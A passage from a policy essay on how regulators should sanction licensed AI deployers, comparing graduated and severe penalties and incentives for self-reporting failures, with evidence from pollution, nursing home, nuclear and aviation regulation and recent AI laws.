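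The records would have to follow a company through mergers, name changes and moves between states. *Why Quantifying Recidivism After Remediation Is So Difficult* describes the many obstacles an education provider met when it tried to track professionals after their remedial courses. Start-ups may be even harder to track because they change their names more often than people do.

A study also needs enough companies to detect an effect. Suppose 10% of deployers break a serious rule each year and frequent inspection cuts that to 8%, an effect about as large as that of penalty points on crashes. A researcher would need around 3,200 companies in each group to detect that difference reliably in a single year. If frequent inspection halved violations, about 430 in each group would be enough. A national licensing system for deployers might cover that many companies, but one limited to the handful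 of frontier developers could not.

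## Whether graded penalties work better than one heavy penalty

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) makes the best-known argument against threatening revocation for every violation instead of using warnings and fines. The case for that threat is that the heaviest penalty deters the most in theory, because a company with a valuable license has reason to obey even if the regulator is unlikely to catch it.

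### Why a credible top makes the lower rungs work

Ayres and Braithwaite drew the sanctions as a pyramid because they thought most enforcement should happen at the bottom. The width of each layer shows its share of the regulator's work. At the base, inspectors try to persuade a firm to comply. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the license or closes the plant for a time, and finally, at the tip, revokes the license permanently. The regulator moves up the pyramid if a firm keeps refusing to comply and back down once it starts complying.

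The upper layers can be effective even if hardly any firm reaches them. Suppose that Larkfield, the invented chatbot company with revenue of $30 million a year, has a fault that would cost $300,000 to fix. If the worst outcome is a $50,000 fine, Larkfield will pay it and keep the fault. If ignoring the fine leads to a 30-day suspension, which would cost about $2.5 million in revenue, Larkfield will fix the fault when it receives the warning letter, which costs the regulator almost nothing to send.

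The threat of a drastic sanction has little credibility when a regulator has no milder penalties to use first. Ayres and Braithwaite describe agencies whose only effective power is to suspend or withdraw a license. Taking a television station off the air is "politically impossible and morally unacceptable" except for the most extraordinary offenses. Criminal law has the same problem, as many police officers decline to arrest drunk drivers where the offense carries mandatory imprisonment.

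Ayres and Braithwaite also imagine five offenses of increasing seriousness and a law whose only two punishments fit the third and fourth. The two mildest offenses go unpunished because either punishment would be excessive. The worst offense gets too light a penalty, so a ruthless enough firm can profit from it.

Escalating penalties also take away the reward for stalling. Langbein and Kerwin, whose model Ayres and Braithwaite discuss, showed that firms often do better by refusing to comply at first, because regulators negotiate. Delay at least postpones the expense of complying and may win concessions, but it works only if the penalty doesn't rise while the firm holds out.

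The case for starting gently comes from Braithwaite's fieldwork in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. Some managers complied only when it paid. Others took expensive steps to help their residents or to obey the law, even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. Treating conscientious managers as suspects insults them and makes them less cooperative. It also deprives inspectors of information, since a staff member usually gave them a useful tip in American and Australian nursing homes.

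For these reasons Ayres and Braithwaite recommend "tit for tat", a strategy from game theory. The regulator cooperates until the firm cheats, then punishes it immediately, and forgives it as soon as it complies again. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, mention an alternative in which regulators respond to an organization's reasons for breaking a rule. Under that approach, Larkfield might get help with testing after forgetting to ask for a child's weight, but a severe penalty after switching off its emergency filter to save time.

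There is little evidence that a severe top penalty keeps enforcement gentle. A study of 96 Australian regulators found a group that never or hardly ever used its enormous powers, such as shutting down broadcasters or stopping production on oil rigs. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns", but they acknowledge that the data can't show how effective the agencies were. A power might go unused because the threat works or because nobody believes it any more. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (Braithwaite, 2014) later qualified the theory by arguing that violence at the top of an enforcement pyramid can be counterproductive, though that limit doesn't directly concern licenses.

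### The argument for punishing hard the first time

Standard economic models often give no reason to penalize repeat violations more heavily. Shimshack and Ward (2018) point out in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings* that the most basic models assume enforcement is free and fines have no ceiling. If a violation does $1 million of harm and the chance of detection is 5%, the regulator can set the fine at $20 million. The expected fine then equals the harm, whether the violation is the firm's first or its fifth. A higher fine for the fifth would push the firm to spend more on prevention than the harm justifies.

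Fines have ceilings in practice. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed in 1998 that considering a firm's record can then improve deterrence, because a first violation brings both a fine and harsher treatment later. In their account, escalation helps only if the ceiling leaves penalties too low.

Winand Emons reached a more surprising result in 2003 for offenders with limited wealth. Suppose a company has assets of $100,000 and two opportunities to break a rule, with a 50% chance of detection each time. The regulator can take at most $100,000 in total and must divide that amount between the penalties for a first and a second offense.

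| Penalty for the first detected violation | Penalty for the second | Largest gain per violation that the penalties deter |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $80,000 | $10,000 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| $100,000 | Nothing | About $33,000 |

The escalating penalties in the top row deter the least. A company faces the $80,000 penalty only after the regulator has caught it once, so it does little to discourage the first violation. Taking everything for the first violation deters more, even though the company can then break the rule again without further penalty. In licensing, the equivalent would be revocation for a first offense.

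The weakness of this argument is that companies also break rules by accident. Suppose a careful deployer still has a 5% chance each year of a serious accidental fault that the regulator detects. If the regulator revoked licenses after the first such fault, 40% of careful deployers would lose theirs within ten years. If it revoked them only after the third, about 1% would. A careless deployer with a 50% chance of a detected fault each year would still have a 95% chance of losing its license in that time under the three-fault rule.

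Graduated penalties therefore separate careful companies from careless ones, but slowly. The careless deployer would keep its license for six years on average, compared with two if its first fault led to revocation. Emons later added accidental violations to the model and found that escalating penalties were best in some cases.

### Small fines and a way out

Many firms comply with rules even though inspections are rare and fines are low. The economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation in 1988, and *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes and tests it. Under his explanation, the regulator divides firms into an ordinary group, which it rarely inspects, and a strict group, which it inspects often. A firm enters the strict group when an inspector finds a violation and can leave after passing an inspection.

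Suppose compliance costs a firm 100 a year and the law caps fines at 50. If the regulator treats every firm alike, none will comply, because even with an inspection every year, a firm that violates the rules pays only 50 a year.

Now suppose that the regulator inspects ordinary firms once in ten years on average and firms in the strict group every year. One clean inspection is enough for release. A firm has three sensible options:

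| What the firm does | How the cost arises | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Always complies | 100 every year | 100 |
| Always violates | Once caught, it stays in the strict group and pays 50 every year | 50 |
| Violates until caught, then complies for a year to get out | 50 in fines and 100 for one year of compliance, over 11 years | About 14 |

The firm chooses the cheapest option. When it is in the strict group, it spends 100 to comply even though the fine for violating is only 50, because a year of compliance is followed by about ten years with little scrutiny. Economists call this leverage. If firms weigh future costs the same as present ones, the scheme can induce a year of compliance from any firm whose compliance costs are below 500, ten times the maximum fine.

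However, the firm still breaks the rule in ten years out of eleven. Cason and Gangadharan point out that the supposedly good firms in the ordinary group cheat, while those in the strict group comply. The scheme therefore encourages a rational firm to move in and out of compliance.

The regulator can get more compliance by making release from the strict group harder, as long as companies still have a realistic way out. If release took eight clean inspections in a row, the cycle would cost the firm about 47 a year, less than the 50 it would pay in fines by never complying, and the firm would comply 44% of the time. If release took ten, the cycle would cost 52.50 a year, so the firm would stop complying and pay the fine forever.

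Cason and Gangadharan tested the scheme on 114 students at Purdue University, who chose whether to comply and earned real money. In one version, compliance cost 200 and the expected fine for violating in the strict group was 150. Students in the strict group complied in 63% of their decisions when a clean inspection gave them a 90% chance of release, and in 51% when the chance was 10%. Harrington's model predicts 100% and 0%, so the students responded to the incentive far less than perfectly calculating firms would. In the ordinary group, they violated about 90% of the time in both cases, as the model predicts.

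Another model, by Joseph Greenberg, adds a third group for habitual offenders, which no firm can leave. Cason and Gangadharan explain that this can reduce violations dramatically, but only if inspectors never make mistakes. If inspectors sometimes fail firms that complied, every firm eventually ends up in the third group. Permanently revoking licenses for repeated faults carries the same risk when an AI regulator's tests are unreliable.

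Another tradition supports small first penalties for social reasons. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share fishing grounds, pastures or irrigation water, and proposed graduated sanctions as one of the principles behind the communities that last. Someone who takes too much for the first time receives a small penalty, and the penalty grows with that person's record of violations. A mild first penalty gives someone who made a mistake a reason to stay in the system.

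The communities Ostrom studied often wrote their own rules, so it is hard to separate the effect of graduated penalties from the effect of choosing them. *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (Van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) uses a laboratory game about a shared resource to examine both effects. It compares graduated penalties with strict ones and considers the argument that people cooperate more under penalties they have chosen because they see those penalties as more legitimate.

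Evidence from games about shared resources would apply only loosely to AI licenses. In those games, the players punish one another and share the loss when somebody takes too much. When a regulator suspends a chatbot company, its competitors may gain. The games also have no counterpart to the patients who suffer from the chatbot's mistakes.

### Escalation against polluters

The strongest numerical evidence for escalation comes from air pollution enforcement. The US Environmental Protection Agency increases fines and scrutiny for plants with repeated or unresolved violations and can designate the worst ones high-priority violators. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) uses enforcement data to model when plants invest in equipment that reduces pollution, then calculates what would happen if penalties no longer depended on a plant's record.

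Without escalating penalties, pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, or fines would have to rise by 519% to keep damage the same. For example, if pollution did $100 million of damage and regulators collected $10 million in fines, ending escalation would mean either $264 million of damage or about $62 million in fines. Escalation may work because a plant with a recent violation invests to avoid the next, larger penalty, so the regulator doesn't have to collect that penalty from most plants. The estimates come from a model of plants' decisions, since no regulator actually ended escalation.

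Shimshack and Ward's study of water pollution suggests the opposite. They start from the fact that punishing a firm takes staff time, incurs court costs and causes political trouble for the regulator. Suppose a regulator threatens two plants with a $10,000 penalty per violation, and one plant violates once a year while the other violates ten times. To maintain the threat, the regulator must penalize the first plant once a year and the second ten times, so maintaining it against the second plant is ten times the burden.

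One study estimated how plants with permits under the US Clean Water Act responded to changes in expected penalties. Frequent violators responded more strongly than other plants, but the cost of punishing them outweighed this difference. An extra unit of enforcement effort prevented more than ten times as many violations when regulators directed it at infrequent violators as when they directed it at frequent ones.

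The two findings are compatible because an agency can gain a great deal from escalation and still take it too far. Blundell and colleagues estimate the loss from abolishing escalation entirely, while Shimshack and Ward ask where regulators who already punish frequent violators far more severely should spend a little more money. Shimshack and Ward don't assume that their result holds for other regulators, but an AI regulator could easily face the same problem if a few frequent violators took up most of its lawyers' time.

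The water data also cast doubt on the lightest sanctions. In an earlier study, Shimshack and Ward (2005) detected no effect on compliance from sanctions without a fine, such as warning letters. An additional fine reduced violations statewide by about two-thirds in the following year, because other plants took it as a sign that the regulator was serious. A warning therefore needs to be backed by fines, including fines that companies can see their competitors paying.

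### Nursing homes that relapsed

Nursing home regulation in the United States shows what can happen when a regulator has a full range of graded penalties but doesn't escalate through them. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the public programs that pay for much of the country's nursing home care. It can order staff training or a correction plan, install a monitor or a temporary manager, impose fines, and refuse to pay for new residents. Its heaviest sanction is termination, which excludes a home from both programs and can force it to close.

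*Nursing Homes* (2007), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), followed 63 homes with a history of harming residents. Between 2000 and 2005, 31 of them went in and out of compliance more than once, and eight did so at least seven times. After correcting their faults, homes stayed in compliance for a median of 133 days. State officials told GAO that the improvement from a sanction might last about six months.

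One Michigan nursing home had nine periods of noncompliance that together lasted 1,060 days, almost half of a six-year period. Inspectors found untreated pressure sores, abuse of residents, medication errors and employees with convictions for abuse. The sanctions did not keep getting heavier. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services refused to pay for new residents for 127 days during the fourth period of noncompliance, but for only 51 days during the ninth. The home was still open in November 2006.

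Several of CMS's rules weakened its graduated sanctions. The agency had promised immediate sanctions for homes that harmed residents on two successive inspections. But a routine inspection without a serious fault cleared the home's record, so the next serious fault counted as its first. A home could also avoid immediate sanctions if it had not yet corrected the first fault when inspectors found the second, because the rule required a period of compliance between them. The 63 homes had 444 citations for harming residents or worse, but only 69 cases qualified for immediate sanctions, and GAO found no record of a sanction in 15 of those.

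The fines were also low. For faults that did not put residents in immediate jeopardy, the median daily fine fell from $500 to $350 during the study, although the maximum was $3,000. Homes that appealed did not have to pay until the appeal ended, which could take years. One official told GAO that CMS hesitated to impose more than $200 a day, partly because larger fines might bankrupt some homes.

CMS rarely carried out the terminations it imposed. Its rules required it to impose 118 on these homes, and it carried out none of them. The homes had six months to correct their faults, and those that did so in time avoided termination. CMS imposed five more terminations at its own discretion and carried out two, and one of those two homes later returned to Medicare. Officials worried that residents would suffer from being moved and might have no other home nearby. Nine other homes closed voluntarily.

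The latest federal findings are similar. *CMS's Special Focus Facility Program for Nursing Homes* (2025), from the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, examined a program that places some of the worst homes in each state under closer supervision. Inspectors visit at least every six months, and a home graduates after two consecutive standard inspections without a serious fault. Between 2013 and 2022, 495 homes graduated. Inspectors found another serious fault at 318 of them, or 64%, within three years. Seventeen did so badly that they had to re-enter the program.

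CMS mostly used fines. It fined 86% of the homes it sanctioned, ordered a correction plan for 37% and required training at 15%. It installed temporary managers at only three homes in ten years, citing its budget and a lack of qualified candidates. One home received 11 fines and no other sanction in more than three years. Since 2017, CMS policy has required a heavier sanction when a home in the program has serious faults on successive inspections, but CMS failed to impose one in 25% of the cases the inspector general checked.

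A nursing home may also keep paying fines because they cost less than fixing the problem. The graduates that stayed out of trouble had about 20 minutes more nursing care per resident per day than those that relapsed. In a home with 100 residents, that is more than 30 hours of staff time a day. If nursing staff cost $30 an hour, the extra care would cost about $900 a day, far more than the $350 median fine that GAO found. The extra care may not be what prevented relapses, because homes with better managers may also hire more nurses.

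The HHS inspector general recommended more sanctions that change how a nursing home operates. CMS disagreed, and in June 2026 the inspector general closed the recommendation as unimplemented.

These two studies show that penalties designed to escalate can in practice amount to a series of small fines. They don't show that one heavy penalty would have worked better, because both looked at nursing homes with especially bad records and neither compared them with similar homes that faced a different set of penalties. The Rockefeller Institute (2026) notes that research on nursing home fines is scarce.

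### The columns for nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a more automatic ladder. Since 2000 it has placed each power reactor in one of the five columns of a table called the Action Matrix, based on inspection findings and performance measures such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. The NRC rates each finding and measure by color, from green (the least serious) through white and yellow to red.

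A plant with only green inputs stays in Column 1 and gets ordinary inspections. A white input moves it to Column 2, where inspectors check that the operator has found the cause and corrected it. More serious findings move it to Column 3 or 4, which bring wider inspections and the attention of more senior officials. A plant in Column 5 may not operate. Once inspectors have closed the finding, the plant can move back.

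Operators can see in advance from the matrix what will follow from a bad result, and the NRC has fewer than 100 reactors to watch, while nursing home regulators have thousands of homes. The NRC reports that the plants' performance has improved since 2000, but every reactor came under the system at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. Better equipment and experience may explain much of the improvement.

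The government has recently loosened the system. A 2025 executive order directed the agency to revise its oversight "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks", according to an NRC staff paper. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), a January 26 decision, approved two changes to the matrix. White findings that the operator identified itself no longer count, although inspectors still follow them up, and several white inputs together no longer move a plant from Column 2 to Column 3.

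The agency added the new criteria to its manual in May (NRC, 2026). The commissioners had also voted in March to scale back the inspection program. Together with changes made in 2025 and others proposed for security inspections, this decision cuts baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

The change to white inputs removes one of the main advantages of a ladder. A series of moderate faults can indicate bad management even when no single fault is alarming. Under the old rule, such a series could bring a plant under closer inspection, but now the plant stays in Column 2 until something more serious happens. It is too early to know whether safety will suffer. Operators of well-run plants will spend less time on inspections, and the commissioners told staff to use data to justify any reductions.

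### How ladders fail

Graded penalties can be too slow. Suppose an AI regulator inspects deployers every six months and must go through five steps before it can suspend a license. A company that never corrects its fault would keep operating for two and a half years. If the regulator misses one step in four, as CMS did, the average delay rises to more than three years. Monthly tests, which are practical for chatbots, would cut that to about seven months, even with the same rate of missed steps.

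Clearing a company's record after a brief improvement is a problem even if the regulator acts quickly. Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to forgive a firm as soon as it complies, but the firm in Harrington's model exploits that forgiveness. A nursing home has to hire and train people to pass its next inspection, but Larkfield could turn its emergency filter on in a few minutes and off again when the testers had gone.

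When a company complies, a regulator can ease its sanctions but keep its record. For example, the regulator could let the company resume normal service after it passes a test, but count any serious fault in the next three years as a repeat. Unannounced tests in that period would make a temporary repair less useful. The probation should eventually end, though. The students complied less often when they had little chance of leaving the strict group, and a deployer that expects to stay on probation forever would also have less reason to improve.

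The most serious failure is a top penalty that the regulator won't use, because it weakens the lesser penalties. If Larkfield believes the regulator will never suspend its license, the fine is again the worst it expects, and paying $50,000 is cheaper than a $300,000 repair. A company can reach this belief by looking at how rarely the regulator has suspended licenses, even if it knows the regulator has the legal power to do so.

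A regulator can make graduated sanctions more credible by adding penalties just below the heaviest one that do less harm to users. CMS's refusal to pay for new residents protects people who already live in a home. An AI regulator could stop a deployer from accepting new customers while letting existing ones keep the service. It could also close a single function, as California can now restrict driverless cars without taking them all off the road, or put an independent engineer in charge of safety settings. These options need money and qualified people, as CMS's three temporary managers show. A ban on new customers would also leave current users exposed to the fault, so it suits a chatbot with poor records better than one that recommends dangerous doses.

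The regulator also needs the power to skip the lower penalties. Graduated penalties make sense for faults that a careful company might commit by accident and that do limited harm each time. They make much less sense for a company that forges its test results, because forgery is deliberate and a company that received only a warning would learn that its first forgery had almost no consequences.

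## Whether license sanctions lead operators to hide failures

A regulator learns about most failures inside a company from the company itself. Punishing the company for the failures it reports gives it a reason to report fewer, and that reason grows with the punishment. Larkfield, the fictional medical chatbot company, told its regulator about eleven wrong doses in April and then left four incidents out of its next report.

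The deployer whose license is worth $100 million faces an extreme version of this problem. Suppose it discovers a serious fault for which the regulator always revokes the license, and the regulator has a 5% chance of finding the fault without help. Keeping quiet has an expected cost of $5 million. Reporting costs $100 million, twenty times as much, because the company hands over the proof. The threat of revocation gives the company good reason to avoid the fault, but once the fault exists, the same threat gives it a strong financial reason not to report it.

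### What a regulator can offer for a confession

In 1994 the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed how a regulator could encourage violators to report themselves without giving up deterrence. If a violator has a 20% chance of being caught and the penalty is 100, it expects to lose 20. If the regulator offers a penalty of 19 to anyone who reports before an inspector arrives, the violator does slightly better by reporting than by waiting. Deterrence hardly changes, because a company deciding whether to break the rule now expects to lose 19 instead of 20.

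If 100 of 1,000 companies are breaking the rule, a regulator that wants to keep the chance of detection at 20% inspects 200 companies a year and finds 20 of the violators. Once it offers the discount for self-reporting, all 100 violators report. It still has to inspect a fifth of the other 900, because violators report only if they risk being caught, so it saves only 20 inspections. The larger benefit is that it learns of 100 violations instead of 20 and can have all of them corrected.

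The discount for reporting has to be larger when detection is less likely. At a 5% chance of detection, the penalty for a company that reports a fault must be below 5% of the penalty for hiding it, or below $5 million for the deployer with the $100 million license. A 30-day suspension would cost that company about $833,000, which is below the limit but more than the $200,000 it could save by skipping safety tests. A regulator could therefore get reports and still deter companies from skipping tests if it suspended those that reported faults and revoked the licenses of those that hid them.

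Kaplow and Shavell's argument assumes that violators know they have broken a rule. A company that never tests its chatbot does not know of any failures to report, and testing costs money. A discount for self-reporting that is large enough to also cover the cost of testing might leave a penalty too small to deter violations. Discounts also need a short deadline, because companies can otherwise wait to see whether anyone notices the failure. If a journalist calls about it, the chance of detection may jump from 5% to 90%, and the company will then want to report a failure that the regulator would soon have discovered anyway.

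In *Truth or Consequences*, Livernois and McKenna try to explain why so many firms comply with pollution limits although the expected penalties are low. In their model, firms have a duty to self-report and the regulator has enforcement power. Under plausible conditions, lower fines then increase compliance.

Suppose a company finds an accidental fault that would cost $60,000 to repair. If it reports the fault, it pays a fine and the repair cost. If it hides the fault, it has a 20% chance of being caught, in which case it pays the fine, the repair cost and a further $300,000 for the concealment.

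| Fine for the fault | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $110,000 | $82,000 | The company hides the fault, and four such faults in five go unrepaired |
| $10,000 | $70,000 | $74,000 | The company reports the fault and repairs it |

In Livernois and McKenna's model, the cheapest way to hold pollution to a given level is to set the fine for noncompliance at zero. A zero fine would be a bad rule for deliberate violations, because Larkfield could switch off its emergency filter, benefit from faster replies for a few months, and then report itself without paying a fine.

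### Immunity for American pilots

Aviation regulators have the longest experience with this problem. In December 1974 an airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary reporting program the following April. The FAA soon decided that people would report more freely to another organization, so it signed an agreement with NASA in August 1975. NASA has received and analyzed the reports since April 1976.

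FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms for reporting. Suppose a pilot crosses onto a runway without clearance and sends NASA a report. NASA stamps the strip of the form that has the pilot's name on it and mails it back without keeping a copy, then removes anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA won't ask for the report or use it against the pilot.

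The FAA may still hear about the runway from a controller. It can then record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct that shows a lack of qualification or competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot can prove, normally with the stamped strip, that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known of it.

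NASA passes reports about accidents and crimes to the authorities without removing the names. These exclusions limit how much the immunity weakens deterrence. Penalties do little to prevent honest slips, so waiving them barely reduces deterrence, and a pilot who deliberately flies into closed airspace can still lose a certificate. Under the "should have known" wording, people can't extend the deadline by avoiding the facts.

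### Denmark's change of law

Denmark is a better test of whether protection increases reporting because it changed its rules abruptly. Danish pilots and airlines once sent reports that the authorities could use to prosecute them and might have to give to the press. In 1997 the freedom of information law forced the aviation regulator to reveal what some reports contained. According to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors, there were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. Penalties had not increased, so publicity alone apparently caused the drop.

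The Danish parliament then voted unanimously to change the law. From August 2001, aviation professionals had to report safety problems, officials could not disclose the reports, and prosecutors could not use them against the person who reported. According to GAIN Working Group E, an international group on aviation safety, air traffic controllers had 72 hours to report, and the immunity did not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence caused by drugs or alcohol. Officials who broke the confidentiality rule could face punishment.

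Controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after it. Most of the increase came from about 930 reports of less serious events, which controllers had not reported before. All 15 of the earlier reports apparently concerned aircraft that had come too close together, and reports of that kind rose to between 40 and 50.

Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) gives an increase of more than 75% in operational reports, which pilots were already filing before the law. That is probably a better guide to what a similar law would do in an industry that already reports some of its failures. But the law both made reporting mandatory and protected people who reported from punishment, and the Danish numbers don't show how much each change contributed to the increase.

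The increase lasted. The regulator received 3,617 reports in 2002 and was still averaging about 3,700 a year in early 2007, whereas the average effect of penalty points on drivers wore off after 16 months. Some of the reports also showed that private pilots kept straying onto runways, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. The regulator ran a campaign, and reported cases fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. A real improvement seems more likely than pilots tiring of reporting this mistake, since the total number of reports held steady.

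### Correction instead of penalties

The FAA extended a similar approach to its ordinary enforcement in 2015. Under this policy, now called the Compliance Program, inspectors respond to most violations with counseling, training or a change in procedures, as long as the violator is willing and able to comply. They still refer cases for penalties when the conduct was reckless, intentional or criminal, or when the violator fails to complete a correction.

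GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020) reports that warning letters and similar administrative actions fell from more than 6,000 in the 2012 fiscal year to fewer than 2,000 in 2019. The number of heavier sanctions (fines, suspensions and revocations) declined only slightly, and the median suspension rose from 60 days to 90.

It is harder to establish whether companies became more honest. FAA officials told GAO that companies no longer felt they had to hide things, and cited an airline that reported many cases of installing the wrong parts. Eight of 13 industry organizations thought the program had improved compliance and openness. Both groups had reasons to like it, though, since inspectors had more freedom and companies paid fewer penalties. The Department of Transportation's inspector general had found that the FAA let one airline operate for nearly two years while many of its aircraft did not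 comply with weight and balance rules.

GAO found that the FAA had not evaluated the program's effects and had no agency-wide plan to do so. Of the eight offices involved, three had begun some evaluation and three did not intend to, including one that said it had not been told to. The FAA has since carried out annual assessments, and GAO closed its recommendation after seeing the evidence in May 2025. The assessments cover matters such as whether companies correct the violations that inspectors find, but they can't show how many violations companies knew about but didn't report.

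### Polluters who turned themselves in

Pilots and controllers are individuals, and most of them have little to gain from an error. For evidence about companies, we can look to environmental law, where the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Audit Policy reduces fines for firms that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them. Unlike the FAA, the EPA receives the disclosures itself, mostly through an online portal.

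In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) examined whether facilities polluted less after disclosing their own violations. They compared 688 facilities that had done so with about 19,300 that had not, matching them by industry and by their inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years. They then counted abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank.

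After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer of these releases than the comparison group would predict, or about one fewer every three years. Nearly all of the improvement came from facilities with clean records, where releases fell by 23%. At facilities with recent violations, they fell by 7%, which could easily be chance. Inspectors seem to have noticed the difference, since they reduced visits to facilities with clean records by 23% but not to those with recent violations. In the published version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011) conclude that firms which disclosed improved and that the lighter enforcement was warranted.

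There are two reasons for caution. A facility may disclose violations because it has just hired a better environmental manager, who would have reduced releases anyway, and matching on past records can't rule this out. The release counts also come from the facilities' own reports to a federal database, so a facility that hid its accidents would look cleaner than it was, though one that has just disclosed a violation seems unlikely to start hiding accidents.

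The study also mentions earlier findings that facilities are more likely to disclose when they have recently been under heavier scrutiny, as Kaplow and Shavell's argument predicts. An AI regulator therefore could not replace its inspectors with a reporting form, because operators would probably stop disclosing failures if inspections stopped.

In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002) compared the violations that firms disclosed under the Audit Policy with those that the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. More than 90% of disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping rather than, for example, excessive emissions. In the journal version of the paper, they question the agency's claim that this record proves the policy a success.

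Firms may have reported paperwork violations because the consequences were minor, and kept quiet about the rest. Paperwork violations may also be more common or easier for internal auditors to spot. Either way, the number of reports is a poor measure of how well a disclosure program works. An AI regulator could receive 900 notices about late filings and mislabeled chat windows and still not hear about a disabled emergency filter.

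### Doctors under complaint

Fear of a regulator can change how people work as well as what they report. Tom Bourne and colleagues (2015) surveyed members of the British Medical Association about complaints procedures. Among doctors with a current or recent complaint, 16.9% reported moderate to severe depression, compared with 9.5% of those who had never had one. The figure was 26.3% among doctors referred to the General Medical Council, which can take away their license. More than 80% of doctors reported practicing defensively in some way, such as by ordering unnecessary tests, and about half reported avoiding difficult procedures or patients.

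Bourne and colleagues invited about 95,600 doctors to take their survey, but only 11% responded and 8% completed it. Doctors with a bad experience had more reason to take part. If 80% of those who finished reported defensive practice, that is around 6,300 people, or less than 7% of those invited. The true share among all British doctors could be almost any figure above that. The survey also can't show whether complaints cause depression, and it did not measure whether doctors concealed mistakes.

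A sanction could also backfire by making a company too cautious. A chatbot company that fears for its license might make its system refuse every question about medicines. Its incident reports would look excellent, but parents who needed a simple answer at night would not get one.

### What AI laws do about silence

Recent AI laws mostly rely on penalties for failing to report incidents and give companies little incentive to come forward. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A large developer that fails to report can owe up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline and allows fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat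 violations. Neither law provides for a lower penalty when a developer reports its own breach, and neither covers a company like Larkfield, which only rents a model.

The California law does not punish an incident as such, so many reports will be harmless to the developer that sends them. But some reports will reveal that the developer broke its own published safety framework, which can also cost up to $1 million. Reporting such a breach risks that one penalty, while staying silent risks two if the developer is caught. On these figures, silence is cheaper whenever the chance of detection is below 50%.

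The European Union's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents they identify to both the provider and the authorities, once its postponed duties for those systems take effect. When officials set a fine, they have to consider whether the company itself notified them of the violation. Reporting may therefore reduce the fine, but a company can't know in advance by how much, so the incentive is weak. The maximum fine is also lower for misleading the authorities than for breaking the high-risk rules, which gives companies some reason to hide violations.

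Texas comes closest to a safe harbor. Under its AI governance act, in force since January 2026, a company has a defense if it discovers its own violation in certain ways, including by attacking its system to find weaknesses. This removes one reason to avoid looking for faults. But the company does not have to tell the state what it found, so neither the regulator nor other companies learn from it.

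New York's licensing bill would strengthen the incentive to hide failures. It doesn't reduce penalties for companies that report their own failures, so an operator with a serious failure could lose its license whether it reported or not. The bill's jail penalty for knowingly lying in a filing may be the only provision that worries the person who signs the filing.

Researchers have suggested ways to learn about failures from people outside the company. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies promise not to sue independent researchers or close their accounts for testing systems in good faith. Heather Frase and Ren Bin Lee Dixon argued the same year for combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public. These proposals would also help a licensing regulator indirectly, by giving companies more reason to report their own failures.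 If outsiders raise the chance of detection from 5% to 20%, the penalty for a self-reported failure can be four times as large before a company prefers to stay silent.

### Who receives the reports

GAIN Working Group E recommends separating the people who collect and analyze reports from those who can impose discipline. For AI, a legislature could put a technical institute in charge of reports and leave sanctions to the licensing authority. The institute would look for patterns and warn other companies. If three medical chatbots made the same dosing mistake after an update to the model they shared, every other company renting that model could hear about it within days.

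Anonymity would be much harder to provide than in aviation. One pilot among thousands can be hard to identify, but a report about a debt-collection assistant run by a law firm in England would more or less identify Garfield. The institute also could not keep a report confidential if it showed that a chatbot was recommending fatal doses. It would need exceptions like NASA's for accidents and crimes, and probably a broader one for continuing danger.

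A regulator can reduce this conflict by separating punishment from safety measures. According to GAIN Working Group E, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority promised not to prosecute people for inadvertent breaches that it knew about only from their reports, unless they had been grossly negligent. It did not rule out action on their licenses, but said that any such action would be for safety rather than punishment. An AI regulator could likewise waive the fine for a reported fault but restrict the dangerous function until the company fixed the fault. The company would still lose some income, so this works only if it expects to lose more by hiding the fault.

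Employees may need protection more than companies do. An engineer who notices that someone has switched off a filter often doesn't profit from it, and reporting it could hurt their career. A confidential channel for staff, with immunity for their own honest mistakes, would give the regulator a source that the owners don't control. It would also fit the aviation evidence better than protecting companies would, since most of that evidence comes from individuals.

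### How much more to punish concealment

A company that reports a failure pays the penalty for the failure. A company that hides it pays the same penalty plus an extra one for concealment, but only if somebody finds out. Reporting is the cheaper choice when:

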